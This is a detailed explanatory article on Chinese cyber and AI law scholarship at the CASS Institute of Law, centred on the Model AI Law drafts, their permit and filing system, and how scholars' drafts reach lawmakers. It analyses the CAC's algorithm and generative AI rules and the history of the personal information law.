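# Cyber and AI law research at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences Institute of Law, 2017–2025

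## The institute, its cyber law researchers, and how scholars' drafts reach Chinese lawmakers

The Institute of Law (法学研究所) is part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body in Beijing under the central government. Its staff publish papers, edit journals and train graduate students. They also draft legislation, sometimes at the request of a government office and sometimes on their own initiative. Between 2017 and 2025, several worked on the law of online platforms, algorithms, personal data and generative AI. A team led by one of them, Zhou Hui, wrote the Model AI Law (人工智能示范法), an unofficial draft of a general AI statute for China, and issued versions of it from August 2023 to March 2025.

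China had no statute of that kind when the team began, and still had none in mid-2026. How much the draft reveals about future law therefore depends a good deal on what Chinese lawmakers do with scholars' drafts. The institute had already been through this process once, with a draft on personal data.

### The institute and its research office

The institute's staff have long helped draft laws. According to *中国社会科学院法学研究所宪法行政法室及学者简介*, a profile from long before the AI work that was reposted on the website 公法评论 (Public Law Review), the institute's constitutional and administrative law office had eight researchers. Over the years, its staff had helped draft or advised on more than a hundred laws and regulations, including the Basic Laws of Hong Kong and Macau. Given the size of the office, they must often have been commenting on drafts written by others.

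In *法学院简介*, a profile of its law school, the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences credits the school's staff with over a hundred projects commissioned by central authorities and a part in more than 400 legislative efforts since the late 1970s, including the Civil Code. The university opened the school in September 2020 and staffs it partly from two CASS institutes, one for law and one for international law. Mo Jihong, the Institute of Law's director, is also the school's dean. The count therefore covers more people than the institute employs, and because it combines drafting with revising and reviewing, it is better evidence that staff had access to lawmakers than that they wrote the laws. Staff members have also lectured to study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body.

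The institute groups researchers into offices by field, and the Cyber and Information Law Research Office (网络与信息法研究室) covers internet and data questions. At least one earlier office covered a similar subject. In November 2015, the news site Huanqiu listed the researcher Chen Xinxin as director of a media and information law office (传媒法与信息法研究室) in *陈欣新 中国社会科学院法学所研究员*. By August 2023, Zhou Hui was deputy director of the cyber and information law office. It is unclear when and why the institute set up the newer office, or whether it grew out of the earlier one, despite their similar names.

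### Three researchers

Zhou Hui studies what he calls private power online. In his book chapter *技术、平台与信息* (Technology, Platforms and Information), he argues that companies providing network services can hold real power over other private parties, and uses the rules of the shopping site Taobao as an example. The publisher lists him as an associate research fellow. He chaired a research project on AI ethics and regulation, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the Model AI Law from August 2023. DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

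Zhou Hanhua, the senior figure, was vice president of the institute in 2021 and had a long record of proposals on personal information protection and open government information. The old profile of the constitutional and administrative law office lists him as one of its administrative law specialists. Tongji University's *Tongji Law School Becomes the First Research Base of CILRC* (2018) also names him as executive vice chairman and secretary general of the China Law Society's committee on cyberspace and information law.

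Zhi Zhenfeng is a research fellow at the institute and chief editor of the blue book on the rule of law online (网络法治蓝皮书), a report series. The newspaper *Legal Daily* interviewed him in July 2026 about plans for AI legislation, and a state news portal republished the interview as *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (Li, 2026).

Of the three, only Zhou Hui has a title that places him in the cyber and information law office. The other two appear in these sources under institute-level titles or, in Zhou Hanhua's case, in a different office years earlier. "The institute's cyber law researchers" therefore refers to a broader group than that office's staff.

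The institute does not endorse everything its researchers write. Their articles, books and interviews carry their own names and opinions. Zhi, for example, introduced his list of priorities for the next three to five years of AI lawmaking as a personal view (个人认为). As a body, the institute runs journals and has taken on drafting assignments from the government. One of its journals is *Global Law Review* (环球法律评论). According to 外国法译评's *更改刊名启事* (2000), the notice of the journal's change of name, it grew out of a periodical of translated legal writing founded in 1979 and mainly introduces and assesses foreign law.

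The Model AI Law belongs with the signed work. Johanna Costigan, a writer who contributed to DigiChina's forum, called it "the CASS Model Law", a handy shorthand that suggests more institutional backing than a team's draft has. Zhi, at the same institute, favours narrow rules first and a general statute later.

### The legal ladder and the rules already on it

"AI law" in China can mean texts with very different legal force. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe four tiers, from highest to lowest, in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*.

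| Tier | Who issues it | Examples that touch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laws (法律) | The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, Personal Information Protection Law |
| Administrative regulations (行政法规) | The State Council, China's cabinet | Network data security regulations, in force from January 2025; regulations on protecting minors online, in force from January 2024 |
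| Departmental rules (部门规章) and local regulations | Ministries and agencies; local legislatures | The three rules on algorithms and generative AI described below; Shanghai's regulations promoting the AI industry |
| Normative documents (规范性文件) | Various authorities | Guidance on matters such as biometric identification and autonomous driving |

Technical standards sit alongside the hierarchy of laws and regulations. Mandatory standards bind everyone. A company that follows a recommended standard may gain a presumption that it has complied with the law, or at least useful evidence in court. In practice, the difference between the two types can be small. DigiChina's *China’s Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance* (2020) gives the example of the Personal Information Security Specification, a national standard that was technically non-binding but still greatly influenced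 companies doing business in China.

When Wang and colleagues wrote, in late 2024, China had neither a general AI law nor an administrative regulation specifically about AI. The top tier has since moved a little: by July 2026 Zhi could point to new AI clauses in the revised Cybersecurity Law. But most of the detailed duties come from the third tier, where the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the agency that leads on algorithms and generative AI, has issued three sets of rules:

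- The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, cover systems that choose or rank what users see.
- The rules on deep synthesis, in force since 10 January 2023, cover software that generates or alters images, sound, video and text, deepfakes included.
- The interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services that produce content for the public.

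All three rely on filing (备案), which means giving the authority specified information about a service. Providers of certain kinds of algorithm must enter the details in the CAC's registry before offering the service in China, and the public can look up much of this information. Wang and colleagues cite an August 2024 count of 2,579 entries: 1,919 for deep synthesis, 446 for information services, 188 for generative AI and 26 at local level.

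A permit (许可) is stricter than filing because the activity may not start without official approval. The Model AI Law would require permits for a list of risky AI products and services and only filing for the rest.

Filing still gives regulators some power. Certain generative AI products also undergo a security review, and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, argued in DigiChina's forum that the registry and the reviews together already gave regulators strong tools. Zhi wants lawmakers, when the time is right, to move filing, transparency duties and safety assessments from departmental rules into higher-ranking legislation, to give them more authority and make enforcement more effective.

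### The personal information draft of 2005

To reach the top tier, a text needs an official sponsor and a place in the legislature's queue. The Standing Committee then normally reviews a bill in three rounds, with periods for public comment. Scholars have no formal role in this procedure. But according to Graham Webster, who introduced DigiChina's forum, one or more groups of scholars may put out their own proposals once the government announces that it will write a law. In his account, some proposals feed directly into the legislative work and visibly influence the official draft, while in other cases the process falters.

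The Personal Information Protection Law faltered on its way to passage, and Zhou Hanhua was involved throughout. He recounted its history in DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021), an interview from two months before the law passed.

In 2001, China's leadership set up a National Informatization Leading Group under Premier Zhu Rongji to push the use of information technology across government and the economy. In 2003 the group's working office, the State Council Informatization Office, commissioned a CASS team led by Zhou to study personal information protection. The team reviewed privacy law in the European Union, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Canada, finished a draft statute in 2005, and published its research as a three-volume series in 2006.

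The team wrote the draft at the request of a government client, but the draft never reached the NPC.

Zhou gives two reasons for the long delay. A government restructuring in 2008 moved informatization work from the State Council's own office to a ministry bureau, which was less able to push it forward. Before 2010, cloud computing and big data had only just appeared, so the misuse of personal data was not yet the public grievance it later became.

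The first reason is convincing but incomplete, because the draft had been finished for about three years by the time of the restructuring. Something else must have delayed it before then, and weak demand is a plausible explanation. Other parts of the same programme were adopted. The NPC system produced an Electronic Signature Law in 2004, and Zhou also recalls working on the Open Government Information Regulations, which he dates to 2008. Those regulations belong to the second tier, where the State Council can act on its own authority.

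While the 2005 draft awaited action, lawmakers addressed personal information in separate measures. They added personal information offences to the Criminal Law in 2009. The Standing Committee passed a decision on protecting information online in 2012, and a revised consumer law followed in 2013. The Cybersecurity Law, in force from June 2017, and the Civil Code of 2020 also included provisions on personal information. A new statute would have to fit with all of these measures, which came after the 2005 draft.

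The official effort restarted in 2018, this time inside the legislature. Dong, Guo and Dong (2020) report in *The Personal Information Protection Law (Draft) was Promulgated for Public Consultation* that the law entered the Standing Committee's legislative plan that September, and that the committee's legal staff and the CAC began research and drafting the same year. The first official draft was released for comment in October 2020. According to China Briefing's *China's Personal Information Protection Law* (2021), a second draft followed in April 2021, and the Standing Committee passed the law on 20 August. It took effect on 1 November, about sixteen years after the CASS team finished its version.

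Webster judges that little of that version is visible in the final text, because technology and the surrounding law had changed so much by the late 2010s that the old draft no longer suited the purpose.

DigiChina's interviewers describe Zhou as an expert involved in both the scholars' draft and the later official draft, and he saw his own thinking in the official one. In a 2018 paper, he had argued that data law should give companies reasons of their own to protect personal information. He gave the official draft's audit rules as an example, since they let companies choose the timing and focus of their compliance audits. He may be right, but companies and regulators could have arrived at flexible audit rules without him, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

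The law departed from Zhou's position on at least one large question. Mingli Shi, a privacy lawyer who also wrote for the forum, recalls that Zhou had argued for a new agency devoted to personal data. The law instead made the CAC the coordinator and left enforcement split among the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and others. Shi compares this to the Chinese saying about nine dragons governing the water, which describes many authorities claiming the same territory.

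Zhou Hui's team published the first version of the Model AI Law a few months after the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law. The team offered its text as a reference for legislative work and said a revised version would follow. Webster called the text's connection to any eventual statute uncertain, and the history of the 2005 draft supports that view.

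## What the researchers argued about algorithms, personal data and generative AI

Zhou Hui wrote about platform power years before his team drafted an AI statute, and Zhou Hanhua had worked on personal data for even longer. Both complained that lawyers were forcing something new into an old legal category. A similar complaint arose after 2023, when regulators applied duties designed for websites to large language models.

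### Why Zhou Hui calls it power

In a chapter on technology, platforms and information, Zhou Hui argues that private companies can hold power, rejecting the traditional legal division between state power and private rights. A company may get power from the state, when a statute authorises it to act or an agency delegates a task to it. It can also have power without a grant from the state, because it has better technology than other private parties, controls the platform they use, or knows more than they do.

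The chapter lists three forms of this power: network rules, nudges and direct intervention. An online marketplace, for example, sets the refund rules for the shops that sell through it, decides how high they appear in search results, and can remove their listings. A shop is free to leave, but it could lose the customers it reaches there.

Chinese legal scholars took up "algorithmic power" around 2018, and Zhou Hui published on it in 2019. Bao Yan (包艳), Ma Weibo (马伟博) and colleagues (2024), who review the idea for management researchers, define it as the control and influence an algorithm has over people's behaviour. They cite Zhou Hui alongside Zhang Linghan, who later led another draft AI statute, so the people behind the two competing drafts share at least one premise. They also cite Neyland and Möllers (2017), who hold that an algorithm has no power of its own. That objection does little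 to weaken Zhou Hui's chapter, in which the company holds the power and technology is one source of it.

The usual branches of law do not adequately address platform power. Administrative law mainly restrains public authorities, and platforms are not public authorities. Contract law does apply to platforms, but it assumes that both sides agreed to the terms. In *公共性视角下平台协议的法律规制研究*, a study of platform agreements, Ma Hui (2025), a law professor at Yangzhou University, argues that this assumption fails because the platform alone decides the terms, uses them to discipline behaviour, and enforces them inside its own system. The agreement then stops working as a means of exchange and becomes a tool for running a private order.

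Zhou Hui argues in *双重秩序视角下的网络平台监管及其制度完善* (2024) that a platform company trades in the market and also governs the activity on its platform, so state law and the company's own rules form two overlapping orders. Zhou Hui therefore proposes mild controls. Regulators should divide duties sensibly between public and private bodies, restrain both kinds of power, and encourage platforms to take part in supervision. They should firmly maintain minimum standards but be cautious about adjusting the platform's own rules.

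Those principles are for regulators, and proposals from outside the institute would be more useful to a seller who has lost a listing. Liu Quan of the Central University of Finance and Economics, in *网络平台的公共性及其实现*, wants platforms to meet basic standards of procedural and substantive fairness when they write and apply rules, with courts reviewing abuses. Ma Hui would let more people take part in drafting platform agreements and require platforms to exclude bias and hear people's views when enforcing them. Liu also points out that platforms use the same power to limit the harm sellers do to others and to make up for what regulators cannot manage, which is a good reason for caution.

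Zhou Hui's article came out in the same year as version 2.0 of the Model AI Law. Its cautious adjustment for platforms is slightly at odds with the draft's permits for AI, unless the permits count as part of the minimum on which regulators do not compromise.

In *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制*, on government use of algorithms, Hao Zhibin (2023) argues that regulation centred on algorithmic power lacks a tight logic, partly because scholars disagree about what the term means. Hao would regulate power and rights together as a single structure. Since that structure still includes private power, the proposal amends the algorithmic power approach more than it rejects it.

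In *数字权力的"第三领域"属性*, Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun (2026) argue that the distinction between public and private does a poor job of explaining who holds digital power and how to regulate it. They place this power in a "third domain" outside both. Zhou Hui had already added a third category, but it is still a private one, so the criticism applies to his scheme too.

In *法社会学视角下的算法规避及其规制*, Qiu Yaokun (2023) writes that people dodge algorithms by staying out of their reach, adjusting to meet their requirements, or confusing them, but concludes that most people don't do this and that algorithmic power works on the whole. Bao and colleagues say the field still needs measuring tools, among other things. Platforms plausibly hold a great deal of power, but so far scholars have done more to argue this than to measure that power.

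Shen Weiwei of the China University of Political Science and Law thinks lawyers overrate transparency as a way to control algorithms. In *算法透明原则的迷思*, published in the institute's own *Global Law Review*, Shen argues that requiring disclosure in advance is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and that regulators do better to hold companies accountable afterwards, with transparency in a supporting role. The CAC's public registry of algorithms partly depends on transparency, so on Shen's view, the court review that Liu proposes would restrain a platform more than an entry in the registry would.

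### Personal data: a public-law right and a reason to comply

Zhou Hanhua disagreed with the civil lawyers. He recounts in *个人信息保护的法律定位* (2020) that the first draft of the General Provisions of the Civil Law, published in June 2016, did not mention personal information. That August, Xu Yuyu, who was about to start university, died after a telephone fraud. The case prompted lawmakers to add personal information to the second draft in November.

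Zhou Hanhua argued that the civil legislation then mistakenly put privacy and personal information protection side by side, although they are fundamentally different systems. Zhou also criticized lawyers' attempts to define personal information protection in terms of traditional civil rights, which led them to argue over whether personal information was a full right or only a protected interest, and whether it belonged with personality rights or property rights. Zhou instead considered control over personal information a new kind of public-law right, which the Personal Information Protection Law should create.

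How the right to personal information is classified affects how it is protected. Wang Qinghua's *个人信息权的体系化解释* (2022) describes two rival camps. Private-law scholars treat personal information as part of a general right of personality or as a kind of property, and rely on lawsuits to remedy harm. Public-law scholars doubt that lawsuits are enough and look to public bodies for protection. Their doubt is reasonable, because someone whose phone number leaks from one of fifty apps will struggle to show which app leaked it, let alone put a figure on the loss.

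Wang reads the 2021 statute as adopting the public-law approach. The statute gives people rights over their data, including the rights to see, copy, correct, delete and transfer it. But the Civil Code kept its own chapter on privacy and personal information, so Zhou Hanhua got about half of what he argued for. Other scholars also argued for the public-law approach, and Wang's reading doesn't show that Zhou's article changed the statute.

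A public-law right is hard to enforce because regulators cannot watch every company that holds data. Zhou Hanhua's 2018 argument about companies' own incentives addresses this problem.

In general economic terms, suppose compliance costs a company *c*, and a violation brings a fine *F* with probability *p*. Good data handling also earns the company a benefit *b*, such as fewer leaks or more trusting customers. A company that cares only about money complies when *b* + *pF* is greater than *c*. A regulator who relies on punishment has to raise *p* or *F*, while a lawmaker who thinks about incentives also tries to raise *b* and lower *c*. The flexible audit rules that Zhou Hanhua praised mostly lower *c*.

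Li Honglei, also at the institute, had earlier wanted companies more involved. His article *论互联网的规制体制*, which gives the number of internet users in China as of September 2013, proposed leaving more internet regulation to industry associations. The government would encourage and supervise the associations and give them a say in its own decisions.

In *大数据时代个人信息保护行业自律的困境与出路*, Zhang Jihong (2018) writes that the US government was encouraging industry to regulate its own handling of personal data as early as the 1990s. Few companies took part, those that did carried out the rules badly, and nobody effectively punished violations. Zhang concludes that self-regulation is necessary but also needs some government intervention. In the terms above, a small *b* and a *p* close to zero produce very little compliance.

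Zhou Hanhua's proposal is less exposed to this than pure self-regulation, because the audits he had in mind are a legal duty. But it has its own weakness, which is that a company that chooses what to audit can pick areas where it expects to find no problems.

### Generated content and the 2023 rules

The CAC published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and adopted a much looser version on 23 May, about six weeks later. It released the final text in July jointly with six other departments. Kawashima (川島) (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, compares the two versions in detail. Kawashima, a scholar at Kobe University, finds these main changes:

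| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who develops or uses generative AI to serve the public in China | Anyone who uses it to serve the public in China; research and internal use are exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Ensure that content is true and accurate | Improve accuracy and reliability, in light of the type of service |
| Training data | Guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Enhance the same qualities |
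| Over-reliance on the service | Prevent it among all users | Prevent it among minors |
| Data sources and algorithms | Hand information over to regulators | Explain them to regulators on request |

The change on accuracy mattered most because language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, and on a strict reading the April wording would have prohibited a service that did this even once.

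The July text was stricter in some respects, adding a duty to use foundation models from lawful sources and a power to take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. It kept the requirements for safety assessments, filing and the labelling of generated content.

Kawashima infers that AI companies and other government departments pushed back against the draft. About two weeks after it was published, Baidu vice president Wu Mengyi said at a conference hosted by Renmin University that the accuracy duty clashed with how the technology works, and urged regulators to target illegal uses instead. Cheng Ying, an engineer at a research institute under the industry ministry, made a similar criticism. On 28 April the Politburo called for attention to general-purpose AI, innovation and risk prevention, in that order.

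This evidence is circumstantial, but the timing and the extra signatures on the final text both fit. Kawashima doesn't name anyone from the CASS Institute of Law among the critics and gives no reason to credit the institute with the change.

The looser wording did not settle whether the duties suit the companies that bear them. Much of the April draft's list of forbidden content matches the CAC's earlier rules for online content, in force since March 2020, and the July text makes a generative AI provider responsible as a producer of online content. A social media company can find and delete a user's post, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so deleting one answer does not prevent the next. The July text partly accounts for this by requiring providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it, remove it and improve the model.

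Later guidance covers how companies build models in more detail. Under technical requirements from February 2024, a developer must check each source of training data and may not use any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It must also filter all its data by keyword. Social media companies have no equivalent task, so regulators did more than apply the old duties to AI developers.

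Qin Ruibiao (2024) argues in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径* that the rules still fit generative AI poorly because they rest on ideas from an earlier generation of AI: sorting systems by risk, holding platforms responsible for what happens on them, and making algorithms transparent. Large models are general-purpose, and companies build many different applications on the same model, which makes responsibility harder to assign. A company that builds a homework helper on someone else's model can filter the answers but usually cannot retrain the model.

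The same difficulty arises in copyright law. Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, says that Chinese governance documents do not distinguish providing content from providing a service, which leaves courts unsure which liability rules to apply. Xiong would keep AI companies in the service category and apply by analogy the rule that a service must act once notified of an infringement. If particular prompts reliably reproduce a protected work, the necessary action could include changing the model's parameters. The adaptation is sensible, although altering a model to suppress one output is much harder than deleting a file.

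If these duties fit poorly, they would be harder to correct once lawmakers moved them into higher-ranking legislation, as Zhi Zhenfeng eventually wants. The Cyberspace Administration of China rewrote its draft in six weeks, but a statute can take years to pass.

### The ethics review project

Kawashima cites version 1.0 of the Model AI Law under the name of a major CASS project on "national conditions", in which the drafting team was to survey how far China had built its systems for AI ethics review and regulation. Version 1.0, which the team published in August 2023, is a draft statute and reports no survey sample or method, so it is poor evidence of how Chinese companies and universities were reviewing AI research at the time.

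Since September 2021, a government expert committee's ethical norms had asked AI developers to strengthen ethics review when collecting data and developing algorithms. On 7 September 2023, three weeks after version 1.0, ten government departments issued trial measures that went further. From that December, organisations working on AI had to set up an ethics committee if their research touched sensitive areas. Outside experts also had to carry out a second review of two kinds of AI project: systems able to mobilise or steer public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems for settings that carry risks to safety or health.

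## The Model AI Law: the case for one statute with permits for listed risks

Zhou Hui argues that the CAC's rules and the ethics review measures rank too low in the legal hierarchy to govern AI on their own. He made the case in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium in Beihang University's social science journal with seven signed parts by eight authors. His part covers version 2.0 of the Model AI Law, and Zhang Linghan's presents the rival Scholars' Draft.

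### Zhou Hui's case for a general law

Zhou first argues that the existing rules' low legal rank limits both what they cover and what regulators can do under them. A single statute could set legal boundaries for developing, providing and using AI. It would apply general safety measures to all AI and add special provisions for high-risk systems and foundation models, which are trained on large amounts of data and can be adapted to many uses.

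He also wants the law to help the industry by removing obstacles to development, tolerating some mistakes in innovation and making regulation more predictable. Where lawmakers cannot yet settle a question, he thinks they should state a principle and leave room for later rules.

Zhou says the drafting group wanted to avoid unclear risk grades because AI changes quickly and vague grades would disrupt companies' plans and raise their costs. The group chose a negative list, a government list of products and services that need a permit. Wang Jun, another drafter, argued that consumers' distrust was holding the industry back and that clear duties would improve the business environment, as Johanna Costigan reports in DigiChina's 2023 forum, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*.

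The argument about rank is stronger than the one about predictability. Han Xuzhi of the East China University of Political Science and Law points out in the same symposium that the CAC's limited remit confines its rules to services, whereas driverless cars and surgical robots are products. The predictability argument is weaker because somebody still has to grade the risks to decide what goes on the list, and companies face uncertainty until the regulator publishes it.

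### Permits and filing in version 1.0

Version 1.0 has 73 articles. Concordia AI translated it for DigiChina as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The draft's definition of AI covers automated systems that have some autonomy, serve particular goals and can affect a physical or virtual environment, for example by predicting, recommending or deciding. The law would also apply to activity abroad that may affect China's national security, its public interest, or the rights of people and organisations in China.

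Under Article 23, a national AI regulator would take the lead in writing the negative list and updating it periodically. It would weigh how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it, destroyed it, or illegally obtained or used it. The second test, which covers sabotage and misuse, is a poor fit for a system that does harm while working as intended, such as a loan model that unfairly turns people down.

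The regulator would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect. Under Article 24, a company with a permit could develop or provide listed services, although Costigan describes them as "off-limits". The company would need the permit before starting development.

Providers of AI outside the list would only need to file. Unlike the CAC's registry, version 1.0 would let them launch first and file within ten working days, but it would extend the duty to all of them. Given the broad definition, a two-person company selling sales forecasts to shops would have to file.

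### One company, two services

Suppose a company had revenue of 2 billion yuan last year. It plans a tool that reads hospital scans, which in this example is on the negative list, and a tool that drafts advertisements, which is not.

For the scan reader, the company must be a legal person established in China, and the main person in charge must be a Chinese citizen. A foreign company's Chinese subsidiary could qualify, but only with a Chinese citizen at its head. The applicant also needs:

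- specialist staff for quality, safety, human supervision and compliance;
- working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review;
- technical safeguards and an emergency plan;
- suitable premises, facilities and funds.

The applicant submits proof of these and a security assessment report. The regulator has 10 working days for a preliminary review and 45 days for a decision, which it can extend by 10 days. Both periods start on the date it accepts the application. If it accepts complete papers on 1 March, a decision is due by 15 April, or by 25 April with the extension.

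| | Scan reader (listed) | Advertisement tool (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Permit, security assessment and security testing | Security testing, with no approval needed |
| Paperwork | Decision within 45 days, or 55 with an extension | Company files within 10 working days of launch; authority issues a number within 30 working days if the papers are complete |
| After a change | New application if the change alters the risk | Updated filing within 10 working days if the filed information changes |
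| Penalty for skipping the step | Order to stop, and a fine of up to 4% of last year's revenue, or 80 million yuan | Order to correct, then up to 1 million yuan for refusing; in serious cases up to 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue |

The rule on changes could be harder for companies to meet than the requirements for the first application. Technical improvements, new uses and new groups of users can require another permit if they alter the risk. A company that updates its model monthly would have to judge each time whether the risk had changed, and a 55-day review could still be under way when the next update was due.

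The 80 million yuan is a maximum that depends on the previous year's revenue. A start-up with no revenue that year would face a maximum fine of zero for operating without a permit, although the regulator could still order it to stop and punish it for other breaches.

The penalty clause also cites the wrong article. Article 63 punishes unpermitted work as a breach of Article 32, but the permit duty is in Article 24, and Article 32 lets people ask the regulator for clarification. Nearby articles have similar problems. Article 61's fines cover breaches of Articles 34 to 51, which omits the security testing in Article 33 and includes Article 51, a list of the regulator's own tasks. In the Chinese text, Article 64 cites Article 42 for cancelling a filing, which Article 49 covers. The drafters probably renumbered the articles without updating the references. These errors are easy to fix in a discussion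 draft, but in an enacted law they would give a fined company an obvious ground for appeal.

### Duties along the supply chain

The Model AI Law separates the developer, which builds and trains a system, from the provider, which offers it commercially or to the public. Most duties fall on the provider. It must tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and manage risks throughout the system's life. It must also keep risk records for at least three years and carry out an audit at least every two years. If a product greatly affects someone's rights, the user can demand an explanation of how it reaches decisions.

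The Model AI Law would require the developer to help with much of this. The developer must supply risk records, subject to trade secrets, and cooperate when users ask for explanations. If an incident is traced to the development stage, the developer must warn every other provider that uses the system and suspend the product until it has solved the problem. In DigiChina's forum, Qiheng Chen called this a clearer division of responsibility than in the 2023 generative AI measures, which treat both upstream and downstream companies as service providers. Chen also thought it would stop developers from using contracts or claims of business secrecy to avoid their share of responsibility.

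However, the definitions leave it unclear whether a developer's duties apply to a company that both trains a model and sells access to it, as many of the largest AI companies do. The Chinese text defines a developer as someone who engages only (仅) in research and development, so under a literal reading such a company is a provider and not a developer.

The gap matters most for Article 43, which puts extra duties on developers of foundation models. They must manage security risks, models and data; set fair rules for companies that build on the model; and stop serving companies that seriously break the law. They must also set up an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and publish a social responsibility report every year. Version 1.0 does not define a foundation model or set a minimum size for one, so a university with a small model could need the same kind of supervisory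 body as a leading AI company.

Jason Zhou of Concordia AI saw the foundation model duties and the provisions on human control as signs that Chinese and international experts were converging on the risks of advanced AI. Article 4 states the general principle that humans should always be able to supervise and control AI. Article 50 requires only providers on the negative list to ensure that a person can intervene or take over at any time while the system runs. The law would therefore secure more or less human control depending on what the regulator lists.

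### Liability and leniency

Under Article 66, a developer or provider that failed in its legal duties is liable when an AI system infringes someone's rights and causes damage, unless it can prove that it was not at fault. This helps the injured person, who would rarely have access to the company's training records or internal tests. But the article does not specify who must prove that the company failed in its duties, which could be just as difficult for an outsider. Prosecutors and consumer organisations could also sue when a violation harms many people.

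Other provisions soften the penalties. The regulator would list minor violations it would not punish. It would also set up a sandbox, where companies test products under special supervision. Article 56 leaves the regulator to decide who may join and how far to reduce their duties and liability.

Article 69 goes further: if an assessment finds a company's compliance programme effective, the company's violation counts as minor and goes unpunished. In criminal cases, prosecutors could decide not to charge the company. This resembles Zhou Hanhua's argument that the law should give companies their own reasons to comply. But Article 69 does not exclude companies that operated without a permit, so a favourable assessment could eliminate the 80 million yuan fine in the example. Much would depend on who carried out the assessment, which the article does not specify.

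### From version 1.1 to version 3.0

The team released version 1.1 on 7 September 2023, about three weeks after the first. Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes it as an update covering safety, the division of duties and legal liability, and says more revisions will follow.

Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. This gave the draft a more direct route to officials than an ordinary academic paper has, but did not guarantee its adoption.

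The main change to the permit system was to its filing requirement. According to Zhou Hui, only providers above a certain number of users would have to file, which would exempt smaller providers and organisations that only develop AI. The forecasting company with two employees would probably not have to file. Listed activities would still need permits.

Version 2.0 also required the regulator to form a committee of ethics experts to study ethical problems and guide reviews. Version 1.0 had only required companies to carry out ethics reviews under national rules. The new version gave state bodies and platform operators duties of their own and offered tax credits to companies that invest in AI safety. Zhou also proposed special AI zones, whose host cities would have more freedom in governing the technology. Wang and colleagues describe the revision as a turn towards incentives for innovation.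 Several of them are also credited on version 3.0, so this is partly an insiders' account, but the changes support their description.

The intellectual property rules address developers' access to training data. Cheng Ying, the engineer at the industry ministry's institute who had criticised the CAC's 2023 draft, reports in the symposium that Chinese developers mostly train large models on foreign open-source datasets, partly because copyright keeps good Chinese material out of reach. Zhou proposes statutory licensing, which lets a developer use a work without permission but normally requires payment, and fair use, which requires neither permission nor payment. He does not specify which material each would cover, so it is unclear when publishers would be paid. The version also covers protection for AI output and how to decide when output infringes someone else's rights, according to Global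 Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024).

The team released version 3.0 on 29 March 2025 at a forum organised by the China Law Society's cyber and information law association. In *Legal Daily*, Yang Xingfang highlights two additions: ethics governance throughout a technology's life, and regular assessment and adjustment of policy. Zhou, Cao and colleagues published a multilingual edition, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, on 28 June, which credits thirty people.

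The same edition presents a safe harbour for generative AI as new. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if the company meets set conditions. This one is meant for cases where it is hard to establish what caused the harm or who was responsible. Cheng suggested a similar rule in 2024, under which a service would avoid liability by removing infringing material once notified. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules*, which appears to describe version 3.0, refers to the team "enhancing" the safe harbour, so an earlier version may already have contained one.

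Version 3.0 also protects whistleblowers. Version 1.0 let anyone report unlawful work on listed AI, but that right is of limited use to an employee who could be dismissed for using it. Zhou and colleagues also list clauses on users' rights, and tax incentives and third-party evaluation to support smaller companies.

### What became of the 2023 criticisms

Jason Zhou and Mingli Shi objected in DigiChina's forum that version 1.0 did not explain what would go on the negative list. Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology it was meant to spare. Jason Zhou added that the draft did not explain how the list related to the science ministry's ethics reviews. Shi's remark that the draft lacked criteria is slightly too strong, because Article 23 contains some. But they are too general for a company to predict whether its product would be listed.

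Zhou Hui defends the list in a 2024 account without naming any product or use that belongs on it. The new filing threshold helps small providers of unlisted AI but does not specify what is listed. The policy assessments in Version 3.0 could prompt the regulator to remove outdated entries, but only after it had written a list. The objection still stands, and it is serious because the list is the draft's central mechanism.

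The drafters did more about open-source models, whose makers publish them for others to use and modify. Chen had complained that version 1.0 did not treat these models separately, although their makers might be researchers who could not afford continuing compliance work. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) added rules for them. According to Zhou Hui, those who provide AI free and as open source could have their liability reduced or removed under certain conditions. They would also get their own compliance guidelines, and government buyers would be encouraged to choose open-source products that meet national standards. MLex reports that the later proposal would clarify when developers may rely on fair use to train open-source foundation models.

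This answers most of Chen's complaint, but Zhou links the relief to liability and guidance and does not mention an exemption from permits. A researcher who wanted to develop a listed model and give it away would still need a permit.

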